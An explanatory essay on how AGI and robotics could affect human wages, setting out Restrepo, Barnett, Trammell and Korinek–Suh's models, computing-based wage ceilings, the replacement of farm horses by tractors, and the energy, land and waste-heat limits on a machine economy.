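The economist Pascual Restrepo has worked out what happens when AI replaces people at different rates in different jobs. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, makes two assumptions: AI can do any kind of work if it has enough computing, and the supply of computing grows without limit. For each kind of work:

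work done = human labour + (computing used ÷ computing needed to replace one person)

The computing needed to do a person's work can be enormous. If patients value a human therapist's warmth, for example, Restrepo includes the extra computing an AI would need to make up for lacking it. For physical work, "computing" means a bundle of inputs that includes energy.

Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of work. The economy cannot keep growing without more and more bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food or defending the country. It can grow without any increase in supplementary work, which might include hospitality, crafts and, Restrepo suggests, academic economics. The argument then has four steps:

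1. Machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one kind, its quantity would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew. It would become so valuable that it would pay to use computers for it.
2. Output becomes additive. Before AGI, people and computers need each other, so more of one makes the other more productive. Once computers can do all bottleneck work, a worker adds exactly as much as the computing that would replace them.
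3. Wages settle at the value of that computing:

   wage = output from one more unit of computing × computing needed to replace the worker

People do whichever work saves the most computing. Those in supplementary jobs that machines don't do earn less than the value of that computing, since machines would take the jobs if the pay were any higher. Labour's share of income tends to zero because it cannot exceed the computing equivalent of all workers divided by the total of human and machine computing, and only the machine part keeps growing.

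The wage in step 3 is an opportunity cost, because an AI system that replaced the worker would use computing that could have done something else. Restrepo's model also weakens Tabarrok's point about imperfect substitutes, because wages in the model stop rising even when AI can replace people at a different rate in every job.

Labour's share of income might take a while to collapse. If each human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, Carlsmith's best guess, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10^24. Restrepo, using an estimate from 2023, puts the world's computing capacity at 10^21, or 8,000 times less. If capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, it would pass the human total around 2032. Restrepo uses a higher range for the brain, 10^16 to 10^18, and the top of that range would delay this until about 2040. Even when computing capacity matches the human total, labour's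 share could be as high as one half.

Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group cannot earn less than they did before AGI. If they did, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce things the old way and earn their old wages. But he acknowledges that this argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, because people in the zone would have to outbid AI companies for them. Benzell and Fradkin discuss this weakness in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast on Restrepo's paper. Benzell imagines people going to the forest for wood and finding that AI has already used it up. Even so, he sees a 71 percent chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today.

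The transition to that point could be gradual or sudden. If computing is scarce, machines take over tasks gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If better algorithms are lacking, a breakthrough can suddenly automate the last task in an occupation, and pay drops immediately to the cost of computing.

### The wage ceiling for mental work

With an estimate of the computing a brain does, Restrepo's wage can be put in dollars:

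hourly wage ceiling = (brain's operations per second ÷ chip's operations per second) × hourly rent of the chip

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, the same as Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers were paying $2.74 an hour to rent one in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. If an H100 could do a person's mental work, an employer would pay the person at most $2.74 an hour for it.

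The table shows how the ceiling might fall. It assumes that each year the price of computing falls by a factor of 1.4 and software improvements cut the computing needed by a factor of three, so the cost of the work falls by a factor of 4.2.

| Computing needed to match a brain | Ceiling now | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 3 cents | under 1 cent | under 1 cent | under 1 cent |
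| 10^15 FLOP/s | $2.74 | 65 cents | 4 cents | under 1 cent |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | $274 | $65 | $3.70 | 21 cents |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | $2,740 | $652 | $37 | $2.10 |

The estimate of how much computing it takes to match a human brain greatly affects the wage ceiling today but matters less over time, because a hundredfold increase in the computing needed delays the ceiling's fall by only about three years. If matching a brain takes 10^17 operations per second, the ceiling drops below $8 an hour, the cost of a person's upkeep at the US poverty guideline, in about two and a half years.

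Evidence from completed work also suggests a low ceiling on wages. On the GDPval tasks, GLM 5.2 cost about $1.04 for each hour of expert work it replaced, even at Amazon's high prices. A human check on every result would raise that to roughly $6.40. AI does not yet limit wages for tasks it cannot do.

Chip rents are less predictable than the table suggests. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the newer B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, up 4.7 percent in a week. Even if rents stopped falling, software improvements alone would lower the $2.74 ceiling to 10 cents in three years.

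AGI would also change the rent on chips. If one H100 could do the work of a $40-an-hour professional, companies would bid for chips until the rent approached $40 an hour. Wages could stay close to their present level while chips were scarce. As factories made more chips, the rent would fall towards the cost of owning one, which is about 75 cents an hour on the assumptions used earlier. Today's rent is therefore probably too low an estimate for the first years of AGI and too high for later ones.

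### The wage ceiling for manual work

For manual work, the ceiling is the robot's cost per effective hour. The late-2026 estimate was $49, but that robot works at half human speed and needs a supervisor. A robot with AGI would need neither allowance:

| Robot | Wage ceiling per hour |
|---|---|
| $100,000, half human speed, supervised | $49 |
| $100,000, human speed, no supervisor | $19 |
| $25,000, human speed, no supervisor | $7 |
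| $10,000, running around the clock, computing almost free (Todd) | $0.80 |

The second and third rows keep the earlier allowance of $1 an hour for computing. Renting a whole H100 for each robot would add $1.74. All these ceilings apply to the full cost of employing someone, so take-home pay would be lower.

With a $100,000 robot, the wage ceiling for manual work is about seven times the $2.74 for mental work. Since people can choose the work that is most expensive to automate, many office workers would do better to switch to manual jobs. But if enough of them switched, they could push manual wages below the ceiling, to a level where nobody would use a robot.

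Better software lowers the wage ceiling for physical work less than the one for mental work, because most of a robot's cost is in its body. For the ceiling to fall from $19 to 80 cents, robots would have to cost a tenth as much and work around the clock.

### Barnett's argument that wages could fall below subsistence

A wage of $2.74 need not mean poverty, because prices would fall too. Suppose a haircut takes half an hour. At a wage of $40 the labour costs $20, and at $2.74 it costs $1.37, so an hour's pay buys two haircuts either way. If machines and people made everything from labour alone, prices would fall in proportion to wages. But food and housing also need land, and AI does not lower the price of land in the same way.

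In an article for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett argues that AGI could push wages below subsistence, and land and other fixed resources are central to his argument. He uses the Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard formula in which output depends on labour, capital and technology. As Tabarrok explains, Barnett treats AI workers as perfect substitutes for people, so AGI is equivalent to a huge increase in the number of workers. At first there are too few tools and buildings for all of them, and wages fall. Investment can eventually supply more tools and buildings, but not more land or other fixed resources.

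A simplified version of the formula shows how large the effect could be:

output = technology × (labour and capital)^0.9 × (fixed resources)^0.1

The exponent of 0.1 means that owners of fixed resources receive 10 percent of income. If labour and capital both increase a thousandfold, output per worker and wages both fall by about half (1,000^-0.1 ≈ 0.5). If fixed resources receive 30 percent of income, wages fall to an eighth of their original level, and technology would have to become eight times as productive to restore them.

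Barnett accepts that AI could speed up technological progress enough to outweigh this loss for a time. But he argues that technology has limits, so progress must eventually end, and wages could collapse then. This prediction is only about what people could earn by working. He is optimistic about how people will live, since they could have income from investments, governments or charity.

Barnett's result does not depend on counting AI as labour, a choice critics have questioned because AI is a kind of machine and machines have raised wages for two centuries. Past machines raised wages because they needed people to operate them, and the machines in Barnett's argument do not.

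Tabarrok mainly objects that AI and people are not perfect substitutes, so more AI would make each person more productive. He adds that higher productivity does not guarantee higher pay. If AI makes the things people produce very abundant, the price of those things could fall faster than people's output rises.

### What decides whether wages rise or fall

The economist Trammell notes that almost every model of full automation predicts a large rise in output and a large fall in labour's share of it. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which effect is larger, and Trammell shows that two properties of the economy determine this.

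The human wage depends on how easily machines replace people and on returns to scale, which describe what happens to output when labour and capital both double. Returns are constant if output also doubles, and decreasing if it less than doubles, perhaps because land is running short.

The table uses production functions from Trammell's essay, where M is the effective amount of machinery and H is the effective amount of human labour. It starts with equal amounts of each and shows how the wage changes as machinery multiplies.

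| Assumptions | Output | Wage with 100 times the machinery | Wage with 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect substitutes, constant returns | (√M + √H)² | 5.5 times higher | 50 times higher |
| Perfect substitutes, constant returns | M + H | unchanged | unchanged |
| Perfect substitutes, decreasing returns | √(M + H) | down 86% | down 99% |
| Perfect substitutes, increasing returns | (M + H)² | 50 times higher | 5,000 times higher |

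People could still earn a decent wage even if a robot could do the same job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. As Trammell explains, with constant returns that kilowatt-hour becomes very valuable because it can produce so much, and people's work can keep its value too. Wages fall in the third row because each extra robot leaves fewer natural resources for everyone else.

The square root in that row makes returns fall very steeply. Natural resources receive a small share of income today, so Trammell considers constant returns a reasonable approximation near current conditions. But Barnett is concerned with an economy that has 10,000 times as many machines, which is far from current conditions. In a comment on the essay, Barnett said that he and Trammell had identified almost exactly the same conditions for falling wages, and that he found them fairly plausible.

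Even if robots are perfect substitutes for workers and returns are constant, wages depend on how expensive robots are. Trammell imagines an economy where workers and robots both use equipment. Adding robots is then like adding people, which need not lower wages if there is enough new equipment for both. If capital receives a third of income, a tenfold increase in the capital needed to build a robot makes wages about 2.2 times higher, while cheaper robots lower wages.

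Wages can also fall because investors stop buying tools for people. Suppose one part of the economy uses only machines and another uses machines and people together. As the machine-only part becomes more productive, investors move their capital there, and people are left with worse equipment. If capital's share of income in the mixed part is a third, technology that helps people must improve half as fast as technology that works alone to keep wages constant. A discussion under the essay *Learning more from horse employment history* considers a similar model, with a pessimistic case in which technology for people improves by 1 to 2 percent a year and robots by 10 percent. Technology for people would have to improve by 5 percent a year to keep wages constant.

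Trammell thinks this movement of capital could matter more than Barnett allows. He expects most people's income to eventually come from investments or redistribution, even if wages stay high.

### Korinek and Suh's four scenarios

Wages could fall even before machines can do everything. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing each needs. Machines first take over the tasks that need the least computing. The tasks complement each other, so doing more of one cannot make up for doing too little of another.

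Early automation raises wages in this model, because people concentrate on the remaining tasks and those tasks become more valuable. Past a certain point, there are more people than those tasks require, so some people do work that machines also do, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of using a machine for that work. New investment can make labour scarce again, so wages depend on how fast capital accumulates relative to automation.

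Korinek and Suh simulate four possible futures:

- In business as usual, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. There is always human work left, and wages keep rising as they have over the past century.
- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything within 20 years. Output grows far faster than in business as usual, but wages collapse as full automation approaches.
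- The aggressive AGI scenario reaches the same point within five years.
- In the last scenario, AI quickly automates many office tasks but leaves a long list of harder ones. Wages collapse at first, then recover once capital has caught up.

Fixed resources such as minerals make the outlook worse, as in Barnett's argument. If AI also automates research, wages and returns to capital both rise. Society could also reserve some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even after machines could do them. Benzell gives the example of a Jewish ceremony in which parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a member of the priestly family. A robot could collect the coins, but rabbis might not accept the ceremony as valid.

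Trammell criticises how Korinek and Suh calculate how far wages collapse. They take a production function fitted to today's economy and make machines and people perfect substitutes, while holding another parameter fixed. Trammell argues that there is no particular reason for holding it fixed, and that other choices would give quite different wages. He says he has confirmed this with Korinek. The size of the collapse in the AGI scenarios therefore deserves little confidence.

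In Korinek and Suh's model, AGI can leave workers worse off. Workers as a group cannot lose in Restrepo's model, largely because they start out producing everything with their own skills and need nothing that anyone else owns. Korinek and Suh's workers depend on capital, and its owners can move it to machines that replace them. Real workers also need buildings, tools and land that others often own, which makes Restrepo's guarantee less reassuring.

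### The assumptions behind the disagreement

Most of these economists agree on the mechanisms and disagree about the conditions:

| Assumption | Wages do better if | Wages do worse if |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | People and machines still complement each other | Machines replace people at the same rate in every job |
| Fixed resources | AI finds more land, minerals and energy, or ways to need less | Machines and people compete for a fixed supply |
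| Investment | Much of it goes into tools that people use | Most of it goes into machines that work alone |
| Technology | Progress continues | Progress stops while the number of machines keeps growing |
| Taste | Customers will pay more for human work | Customers care only about the result |

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which is infinite for perfect substitutes. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI reduces labour's share of income if the elasticity between AI and labour is above 1, but it reduces wages only if the elasticity is above 1 divided by capital's share of income. If capital receives a third of income, wages fall only when the elasticity is above 3. Between 1 and 3, more AI raises wages but reduces labour's share of income.

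Tabarrok cites an elasticity of substitution of just under 2 between high-skilled and low-skilled workers. If AI replaced people about as easily as graduates replace non-graduates, wages would rise. But AI that could do every job, with robots for the physical ones, would surely replace people more easily. The evidence from past automation therefore supports optimism about wages in the next stage of automation more than under AGI.

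### Would people work for less than they need to live on?

When workers live on their wages, pay can't stay below the cost of their upkeep, because they would starve and labour would become scarce. But someone whose pension, dividends or government payment already covers their upkeep might take a job at 50 cents an hour because they enjoy it or want a little more money. If everyone had such an income, the lowest acceptable wage would instead depend on how much people valued their free time, and for pleasant work it could be zero.

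Such low wages could make human work common but almost useless as a source of income. They would also hurt anyone who had no other income and had to compete with people who did.

An employer may not want a human worker even at a wage of zero. Suppose a volunteer in an automated warehouse does work that would take $7 of robot time an hour. Light, heating, wider aisles and safety barriers for the volunteer cost $3 an hour. The volunteer makes a $50 mistake every 20 hours, which averages $2.50 an hour. Ten robots, each costing $7 an hour, also spend three minutes of every hour waiting for the volunteer, which costs $3.50. The volunteer therefore costs the company $9 an hour and saves it $7, a net loss of $2 an hour.

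Costs like these would matter little today, when a worker's output may be worth $50 an hour. They become decisive when a machine can do the same work for only a few dollars an hour. People could avoid some of these costs by working from home or serving customers directly, but not in a factory designed for machines that move too fast for people to be near them safely.

### How tractors replaced farm horses

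The horse is the standard example of a worker whose labour stopped being worth its upkeep. In 1910, according to *Historical Statistics of the United States*, about 27 percent of the country's harvested cropland went to feeding 24 million horses and mules. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) puts the peak number of horses and mules on farms at 26.7 million, in 1918. By 1960 the number was below 3 million, and farms had more than 4.5 million tractors.

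| Year | Cropland used for feed | Tractors' share of farm pulling power | Farms with horses or mules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 90 million acres | 11% | about 93% |
| 1930 | 65 million acres | 40% | 80% |
| 1940 | 43 million acres | 65% | 72% |
| 1950 | 19 million acres | 88% | 54% |
| 1960 | 5 million acres | 97% | 31% (1959) |

The acreage figures come from Olmstead and Rhode's *Cropland-acreage harvested and indexes of cropland use and production per acre* and include land used to grow feed for animals that worked off the farm.

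Until then, new technology had repeatedly helped horses. A horse could pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, and cheaper transport led people to ship far more goods. *Learning more from horse employment history* describes how railways eliminated long-distance coaches but created so much local haulage that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. An observer in 1900 could have made much the same case for horses that Tabarrok makes for people.

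Early tractors could plough but could not work among growing crops, so farmers needed horses as well. The Farmall of 1924 could do both, and rubber tyres later made tractors better at hauling. As late as 1940, more than half of American farms had horses or mules and no tractor.

Horses still had a comparative advantage when machines replaced them. The same essay gives the example of a horse that can plough one acre or carry 5 ton-miles of goods a day (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor that can plough five acres or carry 50 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs an acre, the tractor can carry another 10 ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse's daily upkeep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

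Feed got cheaper, partly because tractors reduced demand for it, and the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. But horses also needed stables, veterinary care and a lot of the farmer's time. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that by 1944 tractors were saving farmers 940 million hours of fieldwork a year and another 760 million hours of animal care. Similar costs could make an employer refuse human labour even if it were free.

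Olmstead and Rhode also explain why many studies found that horses and tractors cost about the same. Horse prices fell as tractors improved, and by 1925 a mature horse was worth less than half as much as in 1915. The low price kept existing horses competitive but made it unprofitable to raise new ones. Breeders cut back sharply, and the average age of farm horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935. By the mid-1920s, animals usually provided only 15 to 30 percent of newly added pulling power, although they still provided most of the total.

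Human wages could be similarly misleading. If people and machines cost about the same for a job, people may have a lasting advantage, or their pay may have fallen to match the cost of the machines. A better test would be whether young people still find it worthwhile to train for the job.

The comparison with horses fails in several ways. Unlike horses, people can use new machines and learn new trades. Tractors made feed cheaper but did little to reduce the cost of stables or care, while AI could lower most of the costs of living. Customers also sometimes specifically want a person, although this can be true of horses too. The United States had about 5.3 million horses in 1999, almost all for recreation.

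The most important difference between horses and people is ownership. Horses had no claim on the land that fed them, so farmers could use it for food crops and cattle once tractors did the work. People own land, shares and houses, and in democracies they vote on taxes and benefits. Falling wages would therefore not have to shrink the human population the way falling prices shrank the number of horses. But people with no property and little political power would be much closer to the horse's position.

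## Would scarce energy or land favour people?

A worker runs on 100 watts, but growing a person's food takes far more land than powering a robot. A diet of wheat needs about 630 square metres, compared with 31 to 41 for the solar panels to run a humanoid robot day and night. If land were scarce, the cost of feeding people would rise much faster than the cost of running machines. Scarce energy or land would favour people mainly over machines that draw more than about a thousand times the power of a brain, or where society would feed those people anyway.

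### When would electricity be the main cost?

Electricity accounts for half of a machine's cost when its price reaches this level:

price per kWh = all other costs ÷ kilowatt-hours used

| Machine | Other costs | Electricity used | Price at which electricity is half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 robot, late 2026 | $24.33 an hour | 0.3 kWh an hour | $81 per kWh |
| Improved $25,000 robot | $7.83 an hour | 0.3 kWh an hour | $26 per kWh |
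| Todd's $10,000 robot, computing almost free | $0.76 an hour | 0.3 kWh an hour | $2.50 per kWh |
| GLM 5.2 on a GDPval task, rented chips | $1.90 a task | 0.16–0.22 kWh a task | $9–12 per kWh |
| Data centre that owns its chips | $7.9 million per megawatt a year | 7.1 million kWh per megawatt a year | $1.12 per kWh |

The robot figures cover only the electricity that the robot's body uses. Epoch AI multiplies the power of AI chips by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling, so an H100 with its supporting equipment draws about 1,750 watts. If the $100,000 robot had an H100 to itself, electricity would make up half its cost when the price of electricity reached about $12 per kWh.

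The GLM figures use the running cost of $1.92 that Zeinali and colleagues measured, plus data-centre overheads. The last row comes from Epoch AI's cost model of a large American data centre, which costs $8.5 million a year for each megawatt of computing equipment. At 8.34 cents per kWh, electricity accounts for about $0.6 million of that, or 7 percent. The electricity price would have to rise 13-fold before electricity cost as much as everything else combined. That threshold would be about 90 cents per kWh if the equipment lasted seven years and about $1.75 if it lasted three. People already pay more than this for each kilowatt-hour of food energy in their groceries.

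Electricity could also become the main cost if hardware got much cheaper. For that to happen at 10 cents per kWh, a robot that worked around the clock for three years would have to cost about $400 to buy and another $400 to maintain. This would not help workers, because the robot would then cost 6 cents an hour in total.

People would be cheaper than machines only if electricity cost far more than it does in most of the table. GLM's work on an average GDPval task is worth $74, which would cover its cost until electricity reached $330 to $440 per kWh. The improved robot would stay cheaper than a $50-an-hour American factory worker until electricity reached about $140 per kWh.

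### Are data centres running out of power?

Companies that build AI data centres often struggle to get enough electricity. The evidence suggests that slow construction and grid connection are the cause, and the world is far from a physical limit on supply.

Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak use. The estimate is based on chip sales, so it measures the power the chips could draw rather than the power they used. Even running at full power all year, the data centres would use 263 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh), less than 1 percent of the electricity the world generates. Solar farms covering an area the size of Luxembourg could produce that much in a year.

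The difficulty is getting power to a particular site at a particular time. Columbia Business School notes that data centres cluster in places with good infrastructure, which could congest the local grid. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) accepts that the grid is under pressure but blames the process by which new projects are connected. ITIF, a think tank that generally favours new technology, wants regulators to reward grid operators for finishing connection studies faster. It also wants tax credits and federal loans to encourage automated applications.

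Construction has continued despite these delays. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Delays can still be expensive, because a chip without power earns no revenue. They also give AI companies a reason to outbid other customers for electricity. If electricity tripled in price, the data centre in Epoch's model would cost only 14 percent more to run, while a household would pay the full increase. ITIF disputes that data-centre growth must raise household bills. Whether it does depends largely on how quickly new supply arrives and who pays for the grid.

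Replacing human labour would not take an impossible amount of electricity either. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers. If AI did 2,000 hours of expert office work a year in place of each worker, and used as much energy per hour of work as GLM, it would need 630 to 840 TWh a year. Humanoid robots working the same hours at human speed would need about 2,450 TWh. The world generated 31,000 TWh in 2024, and consumption has recently grown by about 2.9 percent, or 900 TWh, a year. The office work would take less than one year's growth, and the robots' work less than three years'. Harder tasks could take several times more energy than GLM's, but energy would probably be scarce in the long run only if machines did far more work than people do now.

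### Shulman's energy budget

Carl Shulman expects machines to do exactly that. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he estimates how many of them Earth could power:

1. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, around 10,000 times what people use.
2. Harvesting 5 to 10 percent of it would supply 1 to 2 × 10^16 watts.
3. Divided among eight billion people, this is at least a million watts each.
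4. A million watts could run 50,000 brain equivalents at 20 watts, or 10,000 human-scale robots at 100 watts.

If each of those brain equivalents worked all year at $100 an hour, their labour would be worth about $44 billion per person at today's wages. Shulman rounds this up to more than $50 billion. The figure measures how much work the machines could do and is not a forecast of income.

The calculation assumes that machines will be as efficient as biology, which is physically possible because brains and bodies already work that efficiently. Shulman considers this a cautious assumption about output, because an AI would never sleep and could use much smaller models for easy tasks. But today's machines are less efficient, and engineers may never close the gap completely.

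Shulman's figure of a million watts per person is also optimistic. Solar farms produce roughly 1 gigawatt-hour per hectare each year, or about 11 watts per square metre, according to Our World in Data's *Putting solar panels on land used for biofuels would produce enough electricity* (2026). At that rate, solar farms covering the whole planet, oceans included, would supply about 730,000 watts per person, so reaching a million would require much better panels or other sources of energy. Covering a tenth of the world's ice-free land with today's solar farms would supply about 18,500 watts per person, seven times current energy use.

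| Efficiency of the machines | Brain equivalent or robot | Number per person at 1 million watts | Number per person at 18,500 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as biology | 20 W or 100 W | 50,000 brains or 10,000 robots | 925 brains or 185 robots |
| 10 times less efficient | 200 W or 1 kW | 5,000 brains or 1,000 robots | 93 brains or 19 robots |
| 1,000 times less efficient | 20 kW or 100 kW | 50 brains or 10 robots | 0.9 brains or 0.2 robots |

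With a million watts available per person, machines could outnumber people even if they were 1,000 times less efficient than biology. With 18,500 watts per person, machines that inefficient could not outnumber people, and people would do a large share of all labour. But a 300-watt humanoid uses only three times as much power as a person. An H100 with its supporting equipment uses about 90 times as much power as a brain, so 18,500 watts could run ten H100s per person.

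Building all this would take energy. Shulman says the best solar panels already take less than a year to produce as much energy as was used to make them. They cost about $1 per watt, compared with $1,800 in the 1950s. A very fast expansion would be less efficient, because each new factory would have made fewer panels before the next one had to be built. He also expects some governments to allow rapid construction even if others block it, because the profits would be enormous.

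### The waste-heat limit

Fuel is unlikely to be the final limit on energy use. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate that the oceans contain enough fusion fuel to supply over 20 million times as much energy as all the world's coal, oil, gas and uranium. But nearly all the energy we use ends up as heat, and Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. If we add heat, the planet warms until it radiates the extra amount. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, use a simple formula for the result:

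surface temperature = ((absorbed sunlight + added heat) ÷ σ)^(1/4) + 33

Temperature is in kelvin, sunlight and heat are in watts per square metre of Earth's surface, and the constant σ is 5.67 × 10^-8. The 33 degrees come from the greenhouse effect. Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre of sunlight, so without added heat the formula gives 288 kelvin, or 15°C.

A million watts per person from fusion or other nuclear power would add 16 watts of heat per square metre and warm the planet by about 4°C, not counting knock-on effects such as more water vapour in the air. Abbot and Malani cite climate models in which extra heat equal to 10 to 21 percent of sunlight, or 1.5 to 3.2 million watts per person, starts a runaway greenhouse effect that would make Earth uninhabitable. Shulman's million-watt budget is between a third and two-thirds of that amount. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024)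 models the same problem on other Earth-like planets and finds that continued growth in energy use would harm living things and eventually leave no liquid water.

A sensible limit would be much lower. Earth is currently gaining heat at about 0.6 watts per square metre because of greenhouse gases. If waste heat were allowed to add another 0.6 watts per square metre, each person could use 38,000 watts. That would be enough for 1,900 brain equivalents at 20 watts each, but fewer than two at 20 kilowatts each.

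Solar power largely avoids the problem, because the ground would have turned most of that sunlight into heat anyway. Panels warm the planet only by absorbing light that would otherwise have been reflected into space, as dark panels on bright desert sand would. Solar power could therefore supply far more than 38,000 watts per person without the same warming.

How soon these limits matter depends on growth. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate the time until demand equals all the sunlight that reaches Earth:

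years = ln(sunlight ÷ current demand) ÷ growth rate

At 3 percent growth a year, energy use would reach the limit in about 300 years. At 15 percent, their growth rate for AI, it would take 60, but that assumes all energy use immediately starts growing at AI's rate. They estimate that AI used 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, a share that seems to include other data centres. Starting from that smaller amount, 15 percent growth would take about 100 years to reach the limit.

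Abbot and Malani are more doubtful that growth will continue at such rates. The economy has produced about 1.2 percent more per unit of energy each year since 1965. If that continues and the population stops growing, energy use would rise by only 0.53 percent a year, and the runaway greenhouse would begin in 1,500 to 2,000 years. Under other plausible assumptions, it could begin within a few hundred years or never. But their calculations are based on the history of a human economy, and an economy of machines that build more machines could grow much faster.

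Shulman thinks a machine economy would eventually move off the planet as heat became a problem, since computer chips do not need to be on Earth. The rest of the solar system has about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity to lose heat as Earth does, though farms would be harder to move there than chips.

### From sunlight to work

People and solar-powered machines both run on sunlight, but solar panels capture far more of it than plants do. Plants turn less than 1 percent of sunlight into biomass, while solar panels turn 15 to 20 percent into electricity, according to Our World in Data. *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently* (Leger, Matassa and colleagues, 2021) found that typical solar farms convert only 4.1 to 5.6 percent of the sunlight on their land, because of gaps between panels, dust, heat and electrical losses. It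 also gives the average wheat yield as 1,390 kilocalories per square metre a year, which is 0.11 percent of the sunlight in a place that receives 1,500 kWh per square metre a year.

| Step | Wheat and muscle | Solar farm and motor |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight to food or electricity | 0.11% | 5% |
| Battery | none | 85% |
| Food or electricity to mechanical work | about 14% | 90% |
| Sunlight to work | 0.015% | 3.8% |

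The 14 percent is the share of a day's food energy that a labourer turns into work by delivering 75 watts for eight hours. On these figures, the solar route delivers 250 times as much work from the same sunlight. If only 10 percent of the robot's electricity became mechanical work, as in the Unitree G1's arm, it would still deliver nearly 30 times as much. *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* cites a note to Clamons from the physicist Casey Handmer, who puts the general advantage of solar panels over biomass at about 100 times.

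For mental work, about 17 percent of a person's food energy goes to the brain, so the brain receives 0.019 percent of the sunlight on a wheat field. About 40 percent of a data centre's electricity reaches its AI chips, so the chips receive 2 percent of the sunlight on a solar farm. The chips therefore get about 100 times as much energy as the brain from the same area of land.

### Land for a person and for a machine

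A person who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day needs 876,000 a year. The table shows the area of land needed to supply this and the area of solar farm needed to run several kinds of machine. The solar figures assume between 75 kWh per square metre a year, based on Leger and colleagues, and 100 kWh, based on Our World in Data.

| What the land supports | Land needed |
|---|---|
| Person eating only maize | 330 m² |
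| Person eating only wheat | 630 m² |
| Person, with an average share of the world's farmland | about 6,000 m² |
| 300 W humanoid, running day and night, with charging losses | 31–41 m² |
| H100 with supporting equipment, running day and night | 150–200 m² |
| GLM 5.2 doing 2,000 hours of expert office work | 2–3 m² |

Real diets take much more land than a diet of plain wheat. Farming uses about 38 percent of the world's land, according to *Global land use implications of dietary trends*, and most of the rest is unsuitable for crops or covered by forests and other natural habitats. *Is domestic agricultural production sufficient to meet national food nutrient needs* calculates that a hectare of farmland in Brazil produces enough calories to feed 5.8 people, but the food it delivers feeds fewer than one. Much of the gap is due to animals. *Foodprint 2.0* (Conrad, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found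 that animal foods take up more land than any other part of the American diet. Clamons cites an estimate that a worldwide switch to plant-based diets would reduce the need for arable land by 75 percent.

Food also takes energy to grow, process, transport, refrigerate and cook. The United States uses roughly seven units of energy for every unit people eat, or about 800 watts per person, which could power two humanoid robots continuously. Supplying that energy from solar farms would take another 70 to 95 square metres per person, so most of the land a person needs would still be for crops.

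Solar panels could also power food production. Leger and colleagues studied a process that uses solar electricity, water and carbon dioxide from the air to grow bacteria, then extracts their protein. It could turn up to 0.4 percent of sunlight into food, nearly four times as much as wheat. At that efficiency, supplying one person's calories for a year would take about 160 square metres, though nobody could live on protein alone. The estimate relies on laboratory results for bacterial growth and leaves out the energy needed to build the production facility.

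### Who gains from scarcity?

Expensive energy raises the value of a worker who uses little of it. At $10 per kWh, an H100 with its supporting equipment would cost about $17 an hour more to run than it does now. If one H100 could replace a person's mental work, the most an employer would pay that person would rise by the same amount. An office worker whom society was going to feed anyway would gain from the higher energy price.

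But if electricity is expensive because land is scarce, food becomes expensive too. Suppose competition for land adds 1 cent to the price of a kilowatt-hour. Solar companies could then pay $7,500 to $10,000 more a year for each hectare. An average hectare of wheat yields about 3.5 tonnes, worth $875 at $250 a tonne. Farmers would lease their land to solar companies until wheat became expensive enough to compete.

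| What the 1-cent increase affects | Extra cost per hour of work |
|---|---|
| 300 W humanoid | 0.35 cents |
| H100 with supporting equipment | 1.75 cents |
| Machine 1,000 times less efficient than a brain | 20 cents |
| Wheat for a person who works 2,000 hours a year | 24–32 cents |

Scarce land would add more than ten times as much to the cost of the person's food as to the cost of the H100's electricity. A machine would have to draw 24 to 32 kilowatts, at least 1,200 times the power of a brain, before scarce land raised its costs as much as the person's. At 5 cents instead of 1, a year's wheat would cost at least $2,400, more than twice the World Bank's extreme poverty line. This is one way fixed resources could push wages below subsistence, as Barnett fears.

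Competition between solar panels and food crops for land is a long way off, since panels can go on roofs, car parks and deserts where wheat will not grow. Clamons points out that farming needs land for its water, soil and nutrients more than its sunlight, and that some crops grow better in the partial shade of panels. The world now uses 32 million hectares for biofuels, an area about the size of Poland. Solar farms on that land could produce slightly more electricity than the world generates today. A government could also reserve good farmland for food.

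But governments do not always put food first. The United States has used 144 million tonnes of corn a year to make ethanol, according to Sustainability by Numbers' *Biofuels*. That corn contains enough calories for more than 500 million people, although some of it returns to farms as animal feed. Public policy supports this use of the land even though solar panels would produce far more energy there.

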